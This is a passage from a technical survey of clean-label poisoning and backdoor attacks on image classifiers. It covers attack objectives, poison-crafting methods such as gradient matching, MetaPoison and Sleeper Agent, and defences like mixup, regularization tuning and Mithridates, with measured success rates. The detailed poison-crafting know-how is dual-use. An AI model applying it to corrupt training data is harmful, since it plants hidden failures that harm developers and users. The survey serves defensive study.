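The difference may come from how the two methods treat labels. Under mixup, a patch at 60% strength comes with a label that is 60% the attacker's class, so the patch still predicts the label. Under CutMix, a small patch is usually either fully present or fully absent, but the label depends on how much of the rest of the image remains, so the patch predicts the label less reliably.

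Differential privacy gives a more general reason to expect mixing to help, because it limits how much any one training example, including a poison, can change the model. Borgnia (2022) proved in a later version of *DP-InstaHide* that averaging $k$ images at a time gives at least $k$ times stronger differential privacy than a basic privacy mechanism.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) reports less encouraging results. Mixup reduced the success rate of BadNets, the older attack with false labels, only from 100% to 68%, and that of another backdoor attack from 100% to 96%. Cutout, which blanks out a small square of each image, reduced them to 28% and 50%. The paper concludes that augmentation helps only when the altered images resemble the trigger. These tests used augmentation to erase backdoors from networks that had already learned them, which may be harder than preventing the learning.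 But the conclusion fits the CutMix result, since the rectangle that CutMix pastes into an image resembles a patch trigger.

### Adding generated images

Developers with few training images can use a diffusion model to generate variations of them. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (February 2026), Xiang, Zhao and colleagues tested attacks that put the poisons among these generated images. They used six small datasets, including a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 images per class, and generated four new images for each original.

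Five of the six existing attacks did worse on average with generated images than when the poisons were natural images and the victim used no generated ones. Success rates fell from 22.70% to 7.86% for COMBAT and from 25.31% to 18.35% for Narcissus, both recent clean-label backdoors. The other four attacks could not fall far, since they all scored below 7% even without generated images, and one of them, the BadNets patch with correct labels, rose slightly. The evidence that generated images weaken attacks therefore comes mainly from COMBAT and Narcissus. Both fell even though the attacker had at least four times as many poisons (the poisoned share stayed at about 20% of a larger class).

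Xiang and colleagues attribute the drop to generated images remaining easier to recognise under the trigger, which leaves the victim less reason to learn it. They measured a clean network's average confidence in the correct class for triggered images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}^c}\big[f_c(x+P(x))\big]$$

Here $c$ is the attacker's class, $\mathcal{D}^c$ is the distribution of its images, $P(x)$ is the trigger, and $f_c$ is the network's confidence in class $c$. On ten ImageNet classes, this confidence was 0.33 for natural images and 0.45 for generated ones, as the explanation predicts. On a dataset of pets, it rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, yet COMBAT's success fell from 18% to 4%, so something else must have contributed to that drop.

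Their own attack, InvLBA, changes the compressed representation that the diffusion model turns into an image, instead of the finished pixels. At step 15 of 50, it replaces the representation $z$ with $(1+w)z+b$. The attacker has trained $w$ and $b$ so that a surrogate classifier assigns the resulting images to class $c$. The remaining steps make the change hard to see. When 20 people tried to pick out the poisoned image from a group of five, they failed 80% of the time, the same rate as guessing.

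When the attacker's surrogate model had the same architecture as the victim, InvLBA's success rate averaged 71.74%, ranging from 40% on a dataset of 196 car models to 98% on the small CIFAR-10 dataset. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and victims of three other architectures, success rates on three datasets ranged from 50% to 98% and were above 70% in eight of the nine cases.

This attack needs more access than most published attacks, because the attacker must control image generation. Its success rate may also overstate the poisons' effect. The attacker trains the trigger to fool a surrogate that has seen no poisons, so some triggered images might fool an unpoisoned victim too.

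### Choosing the strength of regularization

Regularization discourages a network from fitting individual training examples too closely. A common form, L2 regularization, adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(w)+\frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

Here a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger penalty. The developer has to choose $\lambda$. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) showed in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* that this choice matters a great deal under attack. They tested logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, against an attacker who wants to raise the classifier's overall error.

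With the regularization strength $\lambda$ chosen on clean data and kept fixed, the attack raised the error sharply. A very large $\lambda$ kept the error stable, but the classifier did poorly even without an attack. When the developer instead chose $\lambda$ on a small set of trusted images while the attacker was adding poisons, the chosen value rose with the number of poisons. The classifier was then about as robust as with the very large $\lambda$, and without an attack it was as accurate as with the value chosen on clean data. Earlier studies that held $\lambda$ fixed therefore made regularization look less useful than it is.

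*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to L1 regularization, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, and to small neural networks, with up to 35% of the training data poisoned. In the networks, the attack could affect later layers more, and using a different penalty for each layer could help.

Applying this result to clean-label attacks would be risky. It comes from attacks that gave poisons false labels and tried to cause as many errors as possible, so the damage showed up on the trusted images, and tuning on those images raised $\lambda$. A triggerless clean-label attack barely changes overall accuracy, so a developer who tunes $\lambda$ on trusted images would see no reason to raise it.

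### Mithridates: searching for settings that resist backdoors

One solution is for developers to plant their own backdoor and measure how easily the network learns it. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) uses this measurement to choose hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate and batch size.

The artificial backdoor covers 5% of an image with a random pattern and gives every such image the same label. It is meant to be easier to learn than any backdoor a real attacker would use. A trigger this large would be pointless for an attacker, because a patch of that size can fool an unpoisoned network. If the network needs many examples to learn the artificial backdoor, it should need even more to learn a realistic one.

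The method has four steps:

1. The developer runs an ordinary hyperparameter search for the highest clean accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 99 models for this.
2. With those settings, the developer trains models on data containing more and more copies of the artificial backdoor, from 0.001% to 1% of the examples. The resistance point is the share at which accuracy on the backdoor task is halfway between its lowest and highest values. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.006%, or three images.
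3. The developer poisons the data at twice this share and searches again, now for settings that keep clean accuracy high and backdoor accuracy low. This took 360 models.
4. The developer measures the resistance point again with the new settings.

A search tool that accepts only one objective can use a weighted difference in step 3:

$$\max_h\;\alpha A_{\text{clean}}(h)-(1-\alpha)A_{\text{backdoor}}(h),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\Delta_{\text{backdoor}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}+\Delta_{\text{backdoor}}}$$

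Here $h$ stands for the hyperparameters and $A$ for accuracy. $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of clean accuracy the developer will accept in return for a drop of $\Delta_{\text{backdoor}}$ in backdoor accuracy. A developer who would accept losing 3 points of clean accuracy to cut backdoor accuracy by 100 points sets $\alpha$ to about 0.97.

The new settings raised the resistance point by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3 and cost 1.3 to 3.3 points of accuracy.

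| Task | Clean accuracy | Resistance point, share of the data | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 3.4 times |
| CelebA (smiling faces) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 3.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 5.3 times |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 2.5 times |
| RTE (text) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 3.9 times |

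The settings also raised the resistance point of four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. For the clean-label attack Narcissus, with $\varepsilon$ raised to 32/255 to make it stronger, the resistance point rose from 0.018% of the data (9 images) to 0.066% (33 images), and clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points. An attacker who can place nine images in a dataset can probably place 33, so the method makes the attack harder without ruling it out.

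Accuracy soon falls sharply as resistance increases. On CIFAR-10, a ninefold increase in the resistance point lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 74.5%, and a hundredfold increase lowered it to 46.9%. Resistant settings may also lower accuracy on rare classes, because a network that learns less from a few poisons also learns less from a few genuine examples. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cats from CIFAR-10, the resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats.

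### Learning rate, schedule and training length

There is much less evidence on the effect of the learning-rate schedule alone. The best is from the Mithridates search on CIFAR-10, where Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov estimated how much of the variation in results each hyperparameter explained.

| Hyperparameter | Importance for clean accuracy | Importance for the artificial backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.01 | 0.07 |
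| Label noise | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Learning rate | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Batch size | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Optimizer | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Gradient noise | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Decay | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Type of schedule | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The type of schedule hardly mattered, and the starting learning rate mattered somewhat more. The optimizer was by far the most important choice for clean accuracy, but it was only one of several important choices for the backdoor. The values in the last column add up to only 0.37, which suggests that combinations of settings matter more than any single setting. However, these models trained for only ten epochs, while the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2021 tests trained for 100 or more, and the schedule may matter more in a longer run.

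Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expect longer training to make backdoors easier to learn, because it gives a network more time to memorize unusual examples. They therefore recommend early stopping. This is plausible, but they kept the number of epochs fixed for each dataset, so they didn't test it.

For gradient matching, there is a theoretical reason to expect the learning rate to matter. Geiping and colleagues proved that a training step on the poisoned data also lowers the attacker's loss if the learning rate $\eta$ satisfies

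$$\eta L<\beta\,(1-\mathcal{B})\,\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|},\qquad \beta<1$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the victim's training loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's loss, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of the attacker's loss can change. The factor $1-\mathcal{B}$ is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, so poisons that match the attacker's gradient more closely tolerate a higher learning rate. A victim who exceeds the limit isn't necessarily safe, because the condition guarantees progress for the attacker but isn't required for it.

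The 2021 tests don't show how the fine-tuning rate or length affects attacks on pre-trained networks, because Schwarzschild and colleagues kept each attack's original setup and didn't vary either setting on its own. In the baselines, the feature collision victim fine-tuned all its layers for 20 epochs at a learning rate of about 0.00016, and the convex polytope victim trained its last layer for 10 epochs at 0.1.

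## Why do attacks that work on fine-tuned models often fail on models trained from scratch?

Feature collision and similar attacks rely on the poisons staying where the attacker placed them in feature space, as they do when the developer retrains only the last layer. If the developer fine-tunes every layer, training can move the poisons to where they are harmless. If the developer trains from scratch, the network learns a different feature space from the one in which the attacker placed the poisons.

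### A worked example with two features

Suppose each image has only two features. Class A images are at $(-1,0)$ and class B images are at $(1,0)$. The target is an A image at $(-1,1)$ that is not in the training set, and the attacker wants the model to classify it as B. The attacker alters a B image until its features are $(-1,0.9)$, right next to the target, and keeps its label as B.

With frozen features, the developer can only fit a linear rule, which outputs B when a score $s$ is positive. On clean data, the rule $s=x_1$ works, and it correctly puts the target in A. But it also puts the poison in A, so training on the poison has to turn the boundary. The rule $s=x_1+1.5\,x_2$, with weights $w=(1,1.5)$, fits all the training points:

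| Point | Position | Score | Output | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A images | $(-1,0)$ | $-1$ | A | A |
| Class B images | $(1,0)$ | $1$ | B | B |
| Poison | $(-1,0.9)$ | $0.35$ | B | B |
| Target | $(-1,1)$ | $0.5$ | B | A |

No other linear rule would have saved the target. The poison lies on the straight line from the class A images to the target, so every linear rule satisfies

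$$s(\text{poison})=0.1\,s(\text{A})+0.9\,s(\text{target})$$

If the rule fits the training data, $s(\text{A})$ is negative and $s(\text{poison})$ is positive, which is possible only if $s(\text{target})$ is positive.

Now suppose the developer also trains the feature layers. The poison's pixels are almost the same as those of an ordinary B image, so a small change in the early layers can move the poison to $(1,0)$ with the rest of its class. The old rule $s=x_1$ then fits every training point again. The target can stay at $(-1,1)$, where its score is $-1$, and the attack fails.

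### The same effect in real networks

Shafahi and colleagues measured the 23-degree rotation in a network with frozen feature layers. When they fine-tuned all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, for only ten epochs at a very low learning rate, the decision boundary barely moved. After this training, a poisoned frog image that had overlapped with the target airplane in feature space was back among the other frogs, and the target was still among the other airplanes. They concluded that the early layers had changed to correct the flaw the attack exploited.

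With 50 poisons that had the target faintly blended in, the boundary still moved by only fractions of a degree, but the target now moved into the poisons' class because the network didn't find features that separated it from all 50. The attack failed if the collision, the blending or the variety of base images was missing. Unusual targets were easier to move. The attack succeeded on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified with the least confidence, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones.

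Features can change far more during training from scratch than during fine-tuning. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) tested feature collision against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and the attack never succeeded at any number of poisons.

### Early transfer-learning tests reused familiar data

Developers normally use transfer learning for a new task with new data, but the early attack papers often tested an easier case. In the feature collision setup that Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt, the developer pre-trains a network on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tunes it on all of CIFAR-10 again, this time with poisons. They point out that this is equivalent to letting the attacker tamper with the training set only for the last few epochs. The hidden-trigger setup also used the same images for both stages.

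They report the same overlap for the convex polytope attack, but it may come from their own reconstruction. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) describe their settings as those of the original paper, and they fine-tuned on images that the network had not seen in pre-training, though these came from the same dataset and ten classes.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a more realistic case by pre-training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuning them on CIFAR-10. The attacker still had access to the victim's feature layers. The table compares the results with the baselines and the earlier test with ResNet-18 victims.

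| Attack | Baseline | ResNet-18 victim, CIFAR-10 only | ResNet-18 victim, CIFAR-100 then CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 4% | 16% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 80% | 2% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 18% | 25% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that every attack except convex polytope does worse when the two datasets are disjoint. Those attacks do worse than their baselines, but three of the four baselines used a different victim network. Compared with the other ResNet-18 test, only the clean-label backdoor did worse. The switch to ResNet-18 can explain the hidden-trigger attack's whole drop from its baseline, and the attack's rise from 18% to 25% between the ResNet-18 tests could be chance. Feature collision probably rose from 4% to 16% because the victim in the CIFAR-10 test retrained every layer, while the victim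 in the CIFAR-100 test presumably kept its feature layers fixed. So these results are weak evidence that new data protects a developer.

The comparison is cleanest for the convex polytope attack, because its baseline already used a ResNet-18 victim with frozen features. The study does not explain why the attack improved. Features learned on CIFAR-100 may separate the CIFAR-10 classes less sharply, so the same pixel changes would move a poison further into another class. The lower accuracy of these networks is consistent with this explanation. ResNet-18 reached 80% on CIFAR-10 after transfer from CIFAR-100, though with only 2,500 training images, and 87% when trained on all of CIFAR-10 without augmentation.

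But the improvement may not be real. The same study's experiment on dataset size includes a test with five poisons among 500 CIFAR-10 images, which appears to be the baseline setup that gave 88%, yet the reported success rate there is 100% in 50 trials. The attack also doesn't always succeed on CIFAR-100 features. Its score was a third or less in the study's standardized benchmark, which has a larger fine-tuning set and a tighter limit on pixel changes.

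### Bullseye Polytope puts the target in the middle

The convex polytope attack's loss reaches zero as soon as the target is inside the region between the poisons, so the algorithm does not move the target any deeper. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the target tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference between the surrogate's features and the victim's can put it outside.

Their attack, Bullseye Polytope, drops the adjustable weights and requires the plain average of the poisons to match the target:

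$$\min_{\{x_j\}}\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}f_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x_j-b_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

As before, $f_i$ is the feature function of surrogate $i$, $t$ the target, $x_j$ a poison and $b_j$ its base image.

A short calculation shows why centring helps when the features are frozen. Let $s(z)=w\cdot z+b$ be the victim's score for the poisons' class, $z_j$ the victim's features for poison $j$, and $z_t$ those for the target. If $z_t=\sum_j c_jz_j+e$, where the weights $c_j$ add up to 1 and $e$ is the error from using a surrogate, then

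$$s(z_t)=\sum_j c_j\,s(z_j)+w\cdot e$$

The target's score is a weighted average of the poisons' scores, plus an error. If the poisons' scores vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_j c_j^2$, which is smallest when all $k$ weights equal $1/k$. For five poisons, equal weights give $0.2\,\sigma^2$. One weight of 0.6 and four of 0.1, roughly as uneven as the weights in the convex polytope attack, give $0.4\,\sigma^2$. Uneven weights make the attack depend heavily on one or two poisons, which can fail. In one set of tests with five poisons, the victim models classified only 84% of the poisons as the attacker needed.

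Aghakhani and colleagues ran nine versions with fixed but unequal weights to check that centring mattered, not just fixing the weights. Success generally rose as the weights became more even, most clearly on architectures that were not among the surrogates.

The main tests kept Zhu and colleagues' setup of five poisons among 500 fine-tuning images. The best-tested version of Bullseye Polytope averages each poison's features over three random dropout settings. It beat the convex polytope attack by about 7 percentage points when victims retrained only the last layer and by about 27 points when they retrained every layer. In the second case, both attacks matched features at several layers. Without the dropout averaging, Bullseye Polytope took 47 minutes in the last-layer tests, while the convex polytope attack took 1,002. It was about 20 times faster because it doesn't have to search for weights.

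The centring attack's advantage over the convex polytope attack almost disappeared when the surrogates and the victim's feature layers shared no training images. Both attacks then succeeded only 20–25% of the time, even though the victim's features were frozen. Centring allows for small differences between surrogate and victim, but apparently not for differences this large.

### MetaPoison looks a few training steps ahead

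An attacker who expects training from scratch has to predict how the whole network will learn. Let $\delta$ be the changes to the poisons, $\theta$ the victim's weights, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ the ordinary training loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ a loss that is low when the model gives the target the attacker's label. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(\delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta;\delta)$$

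Solving this exactly would mean tracing the effect of every pixel through the entire training run, which is impractical for a deep network. MetaPoison, the attack of Huang and colleagues, looks only two steps ahead:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_0;\delta),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_1;\delta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The attacker computes how $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$ depends on each poisoned pixel and adjusts the pixels to lower it.

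Poisons made this way for a single network work only at that network's current weights, so the attacker uses 24 surrogate networks at different stages of training and averages the loss over them. After each adjustment of the poisons, every surrogate trains for one more epoch, and a surrogate that finishes training starts again from new random weights. The poisons then have to work at any stage of training and from many starting points.

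On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned, MetaPoison's success rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the architectures and class pairs tested. When the poisons were dog images and the targets were birds, the rate on ResNet20 was 72%, measured on ten targets with six victim models each. The poisons had pixel changes of up to 8/255 and a slight recolouring, which most other attacks don't use. The victim models were trained without augmentation, and the ResNet20 models reached only about 80% clean accuracy. The lack of augmentation probably helps explain why MetaPoison did worse when Geiping and colleagues tested it with augmentation, although they also changed the network and the limits on the poisons.

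Ablation tests, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, support most of the design. With one surrogate instead of 24, the poisons were ineffective. Without restarts from new random weights, success fell from 60% to 51%. Looking one step ahead was clearly worse than looking two steps ahead, but two to nine steps gave similar results. The poisons kept improving for up to 200 rounds of adjustment, although the attacker's own loss had stopped falling after about 25.

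This loss never fell far enough for two steps of training to change the target's class. The attack depends on many small effects adding up over a full training run. Huang and colleagues plotted the features from one successful attack and found that the target moved gradually from its own class to the poisons' class over 200 epochs. In the early layers of the finished network, the poisons were still among the images of the target's class. The poisons and the target moved to the other class together, only in the last feature layer, whereas in the worked example the poison moves to class B and leaves the target behind.

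### Gradient matching imitates a false label

The simplest way to make a network misclassify the target would be to put the target in the training set with a false label. Gradient matching, the attack of Geiping and colleagues, imitates the weight update that this would cause. With $P$ poisons, the attacker minimizes

$$\mathcal{B}(\delta)=1-\frac{\big\langle\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},\;\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x_i+\delta_i,y_i)\big\rangle}{\big\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big\|\;\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x_i+\delta_i,y_i)\big\|}$$

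where $x_i$ is a base image, $\delta_i$ the change to it and $y_i$ its correct label. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the update that a falsely labelled target would cause and the one that the poisons cause. $\mathcal{B}$ is zero when the two point the same way. The gradients cover the weights of every layer, whereas feature collision considers only the output of the last feature layer.

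The attacker computes $\mathcal{B}$ on one network that has already trained on clean data, so the match may not hold at other weights. Geiping and colleagues tested this by tracking the angle while a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. With poisons in the data, the average update pointed slightly towards the attacker's goal throughout training. With clean data, it soon pointed away, because ordinary training teaches the network to classify images like the target correctly.

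They also swapped objectives while keeping the rest of their method the same, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and every victim trained from scratch.

| Objective | Six-layer network, $\varepsilon$ = 32/255 | ResNet-18, $\varepsilon$ = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 80 victims, so feature collision succeeded once on ResNet-18. The two feature-based objectives did much better on the small network, but the pixel changes allowed there were also twice as large, so it's unclear how much network size mattered.

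Feature-based attacks sometimes succeed on larger networks trained from scratch. In later tests by Chen and colleagues, feature collision succeeded 28% of the time on ResNet-18, but the targets were photographs of cars from outside CIFAR-10, and models may be easier to fool on such unusual images. In the 2021 benchmark, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time against models trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

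On ResNet-18, success fell from 91% to 61% when the attacker tried to match the size of the update as well as its direction, by minimizing the squared distance between the two gradients. On very narrow versions of the network, the squared distance worked better than matching direction alone. Cutting the optimization from 250 steps to 50 lowered success to 40%.

Gradient matching is also fast enough to use on large datasets. Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet with MetaPoison would take more than 500 days on one GPU, while their attack took less than four hours. With 0.05% of the ImageNet training images poisoned and $\varepsilon$ at 8/255, it succeeded on eight of ten ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch, each with a different target.

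### Sleeper Agent retrains its surrogate

Gradient matching gets harder with several targets. When the same poison budget, 1% of CIFAR-10, was used for four targets instead of one, success per target fell from 90% to 36%. A backdoor has to work on any source-class image that carries the trigger, including images the attacker has never seen.

For their Sleeper Agent attack, Souri and colleagues replaced the single target with an average over $K$ training images from the source class, each with the trigger pasted on:

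$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(T(x_i),y^*;\theta\big)$$

Here $T$ pastes the trigger onto an image and $y^*$ is the class the attacker wants. The poisons never contain the trigger. This change alone gave modest results, so the attack adds two steps. First, the attacker chooses the images with the largest training gradients as base images, since these have the most influence on the weights. Second, the attacker retrains the surrogate at four points during the optimization on data that include the current poisons. Without this retraining, the poisons would be fitted to a network trained only on clean data, while the victim trains on the poisons too.

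| Version of the attack (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 1% poisoned) | Success |
|---|---|
| Trigger always in the bottom right corner | 19% |
| Trigger in random positions | 34% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59% |
| Random positions and selected base images | 63% |
| All three | 85% |

The standard errors are between 3 and 6 points, so each addition clearly helps. The gain from combining retraining and selection is about the sum of their separate gains. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, retraining the surrogate twice raised the success rate from 22% to 44%.

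Retraining a single surrogate is not enough when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. Poisons crafted on a retrained ResNet-18 succeeded only about 30% of the time on MobileNetV2 and VGG11. Poisons crafted on four networks, none of which shared the victim's architecture, succeeded 54% of the time on average, even without retraining.

Souri and colleagues also tested the two older clean-label backdoors on three architectures trained from scratch, with the same class pairs and limits. The hidden-trigger attack averaged 4.1% success, the clean-label backdoor 3.7% and Sleeper Agent 80.5%. The frozen-feature explanation accounts for the hidden-trigger result but not the clean-label one, because the clean-label backdoor was designed for training from scratch and reached 86% in the 2021 baseline. The researchers had faded its visible patch to fit the limit of 16/255, which would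 make the trigger harder to learn. Their ResNet-18 victim models also reached 92% clean accuracy, so the researchers probably used augmentation, which had almost stopped this attack in the 2021 tests.

### Some attacks weaken under fine-tuning

The clean-label backdoor also shows that an attack can work on a model trained from scratch and fail on a fine-tuned one. It succeeded 80% of the time on ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but 2% of the time on those pre-trained on CIFAR-100. This is likely because the attack relies on the network learning to recognise the trigger. Feature layers trained only on clean images may hardly respond to a patch of 3×3 pixels, and if the developer then freezes them, the last layer receives little signal from the trigger. However, the CIFAR-100 networks had also trained with augmentation, and no test separates its effect from that of pre-training.

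Pan and colleagues found a similar problem with the blended trigger, a faint pattern laid over the whole image and used with false labels. The attack reached 95% success on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch with 5% of the data poisoned. It reached 94% with 20% poisoned when the developer retrained only the last layer of a network pre-trained on ImageNet. When the developer fine-tuned every layer, the attack could not reach a high success rate, and the researchers left it out of those tests. They don't explain the low success rate. The reason can't be that frozen features don't respond to the trigger, because the attack worked with frozen features.

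Other attacks carry over well. Sleeper Agent reached 99% success in Pan and colleagues' tests of full fine-tuning, compared with 77% from scratch, but the fine-tuning tests poisoned 5% of the data instead of 1%. When Huang and colleagues used MetaPoison against a pre-trained network whose weights the attacker knew, it succeeded every time with about 25 poisoned images out of 50,000.

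## How should the attacker's budget be counted?

Papers usually give an attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. That isn't enough to compare two attacks, because the same percentage can produce very different success rates in datasets of different sizes. A usable description also includes the number of poisoned examples, the size of the base class, the largest permitted pixel change and, for a backdoor, the size and pattern of the trigger.

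### One percent of a small dataset and of a large one

Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 CIFAR-10 images to all 50,000. They otherwise left each attack's baseline setup unchanged.

| Poisons and training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
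| 25 in 2,500 | 67% | 98% | 2% | 43% |
| 100 in 10,000 | 72% | 82% | 4% | 55% |
| 300 in 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 500 in 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Convex polytope is the strongest attack with 500 images and the weakest with 50,000, while the clean-label backdoor goes from weakest to strongest. The standard errors are at most about 7 points.

The study doesn't explain these trends, but training length may be part of the reason. The feature collision victim trains for 20 epochs in batches of 128 images. If those settings stayed the same, it made about 80 weight updates on the smallest dataset and about 7,800 on the largest, so its features had much more time to change. The convex polytope attack requires the victim to fit every poison, but the victim trains only its last layer. That layer can easily fit 500 images but may not be able to fit every poison among 50,000.

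Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test in their benchmark's uniform setting, where every attack targets the same ResNet-18, with feature layers pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and then frozen. The curves looked quite different. Convex polytope peaked at 33% with 25 poisons in 2,500 images and fell to 4% with 500 in 50,000. Feature collision varied between 10% and 23% with no clear trend once there were at least 10 poisons. The clean-label backdoor never exceeded 5%, so its rise to 92% depended on training from scratch.

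The ensemble tests also used this setting, but kept the dataset at 2,500 images. Comparing their white-box, single-surrogate results with the new ones shows the effect of increasing only the amount of clean data while the number of poisons stays fixed.

| Poisons | Feature collision, 2,500 images | Feature collision, 1% of the data | Convex polytope, 2,500 images | Convex polytope, 1% of the data |
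|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 10% | 24% | 19% |
| 100 | 59% | 23% | 38% | 19% |
| 250 | 93% | 14% | 49% | 2% |

With 250 poisons, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time among 2,500 images and 14% of the time among 25,000. The 93% is an extreme case because those poisons made up the whole base class. For this attack on frozen features, the percentage of poisons is a better guide to success than the count. Neither is a reliable guide for convex polytope, whose success fell as the training set grew, whether the percentage or the number of poisons was held fixed.

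### Pixel changes

An attacker who may change each image more can usually do more with the same number of images. For small changes, the most that an attacker can raise any score inside a network is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. The norm on the right adds up the effects of all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, and doubling $\varepsilon$ doubles their combined effect.

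Schwarzschild and colleagues tested all four attacks with $\varepsilon$ at 8/255, a common limit in research on adversarial images.

| | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline limit, in 255ths | None | 25.5 | 16 | 16 |
| Baseline success | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Success with a limit of 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |

They conclude that the tighter limit weakens every attack. The evidence is strong for feature collision and the clean-label backdoor, but the other two drops are only about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the limit changed for the hidden-trigger attack, because the study's appendix gives that attack's baseline limit as 16/255 in one place and 8/255 in another.

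Feature collision probably collapsed because the 8/255 limit rules out blending the target into each poison at 30% opacity, which can change a pixel by up to 76/255. The attack needs this blending when the victim retrains every layer. For the clean-label backdoor, the limit applies to the finished image, including the patch. A smaller $\varepsilon$ therefore weakens the attack by leaving the bird or truck easier to recognise and by making the trigger fainter.

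Large changes to an image also undermine the claim that its label is clean. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat image that feature collision made unrecognisable and an airplane image that convex polytope covered in heavy noise. A person checking the data could not confirm that the first image shows a cat, and might discard both as corrupted. The labels are nominally correct, but the attacks lose the advantage correct labels are supposed to give. Their success rates shouldn't be compared with those of attacks whose poisons look normal.

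A limit on pixel changes only roughly measures how suspicious an image looks. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding automated detection may often matter more than looking natural, but they chose the pixel limit because most of the attacks they studied are designed to produce poisons that look unaltered to people.

### The size and pattern of the trigger

A larger trigger is easier for a network to learn and changes the image more at test time. The original hidden-trigger attack used an 8×8 patch and the original clean-label backdoor attack used a 3×3 patch, so Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both at several sizes.

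| Patch | Share of a CIFAR-10 image | Hidden-trigger backdoor | Clean-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.9% | 20% | 86% |
| 5×5 | 2.4% | 33% | 97% |
| 8×8 | 6.3% | 69% | 100% |

The two attacks are 17 points apart in the baselines, but 66 points apart when both use the same 3×3 patch. Poisoning may also not explain all of the success with the 8×8 patch, because a patch this large can fool an unpoisoned network.

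The trigger's pattern can matter even more than its size. The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 2% when it used the hidden-trigger patch shrunk to 3×3. The hidden-trigger attack still reached 51% when it used the clean-label backdoor's patch enlarged to 8×8. Two papers that both report "a 3×3 trigger" may therefore have given their attackers very different chances of success.

### Correct labels limit the number of poisons

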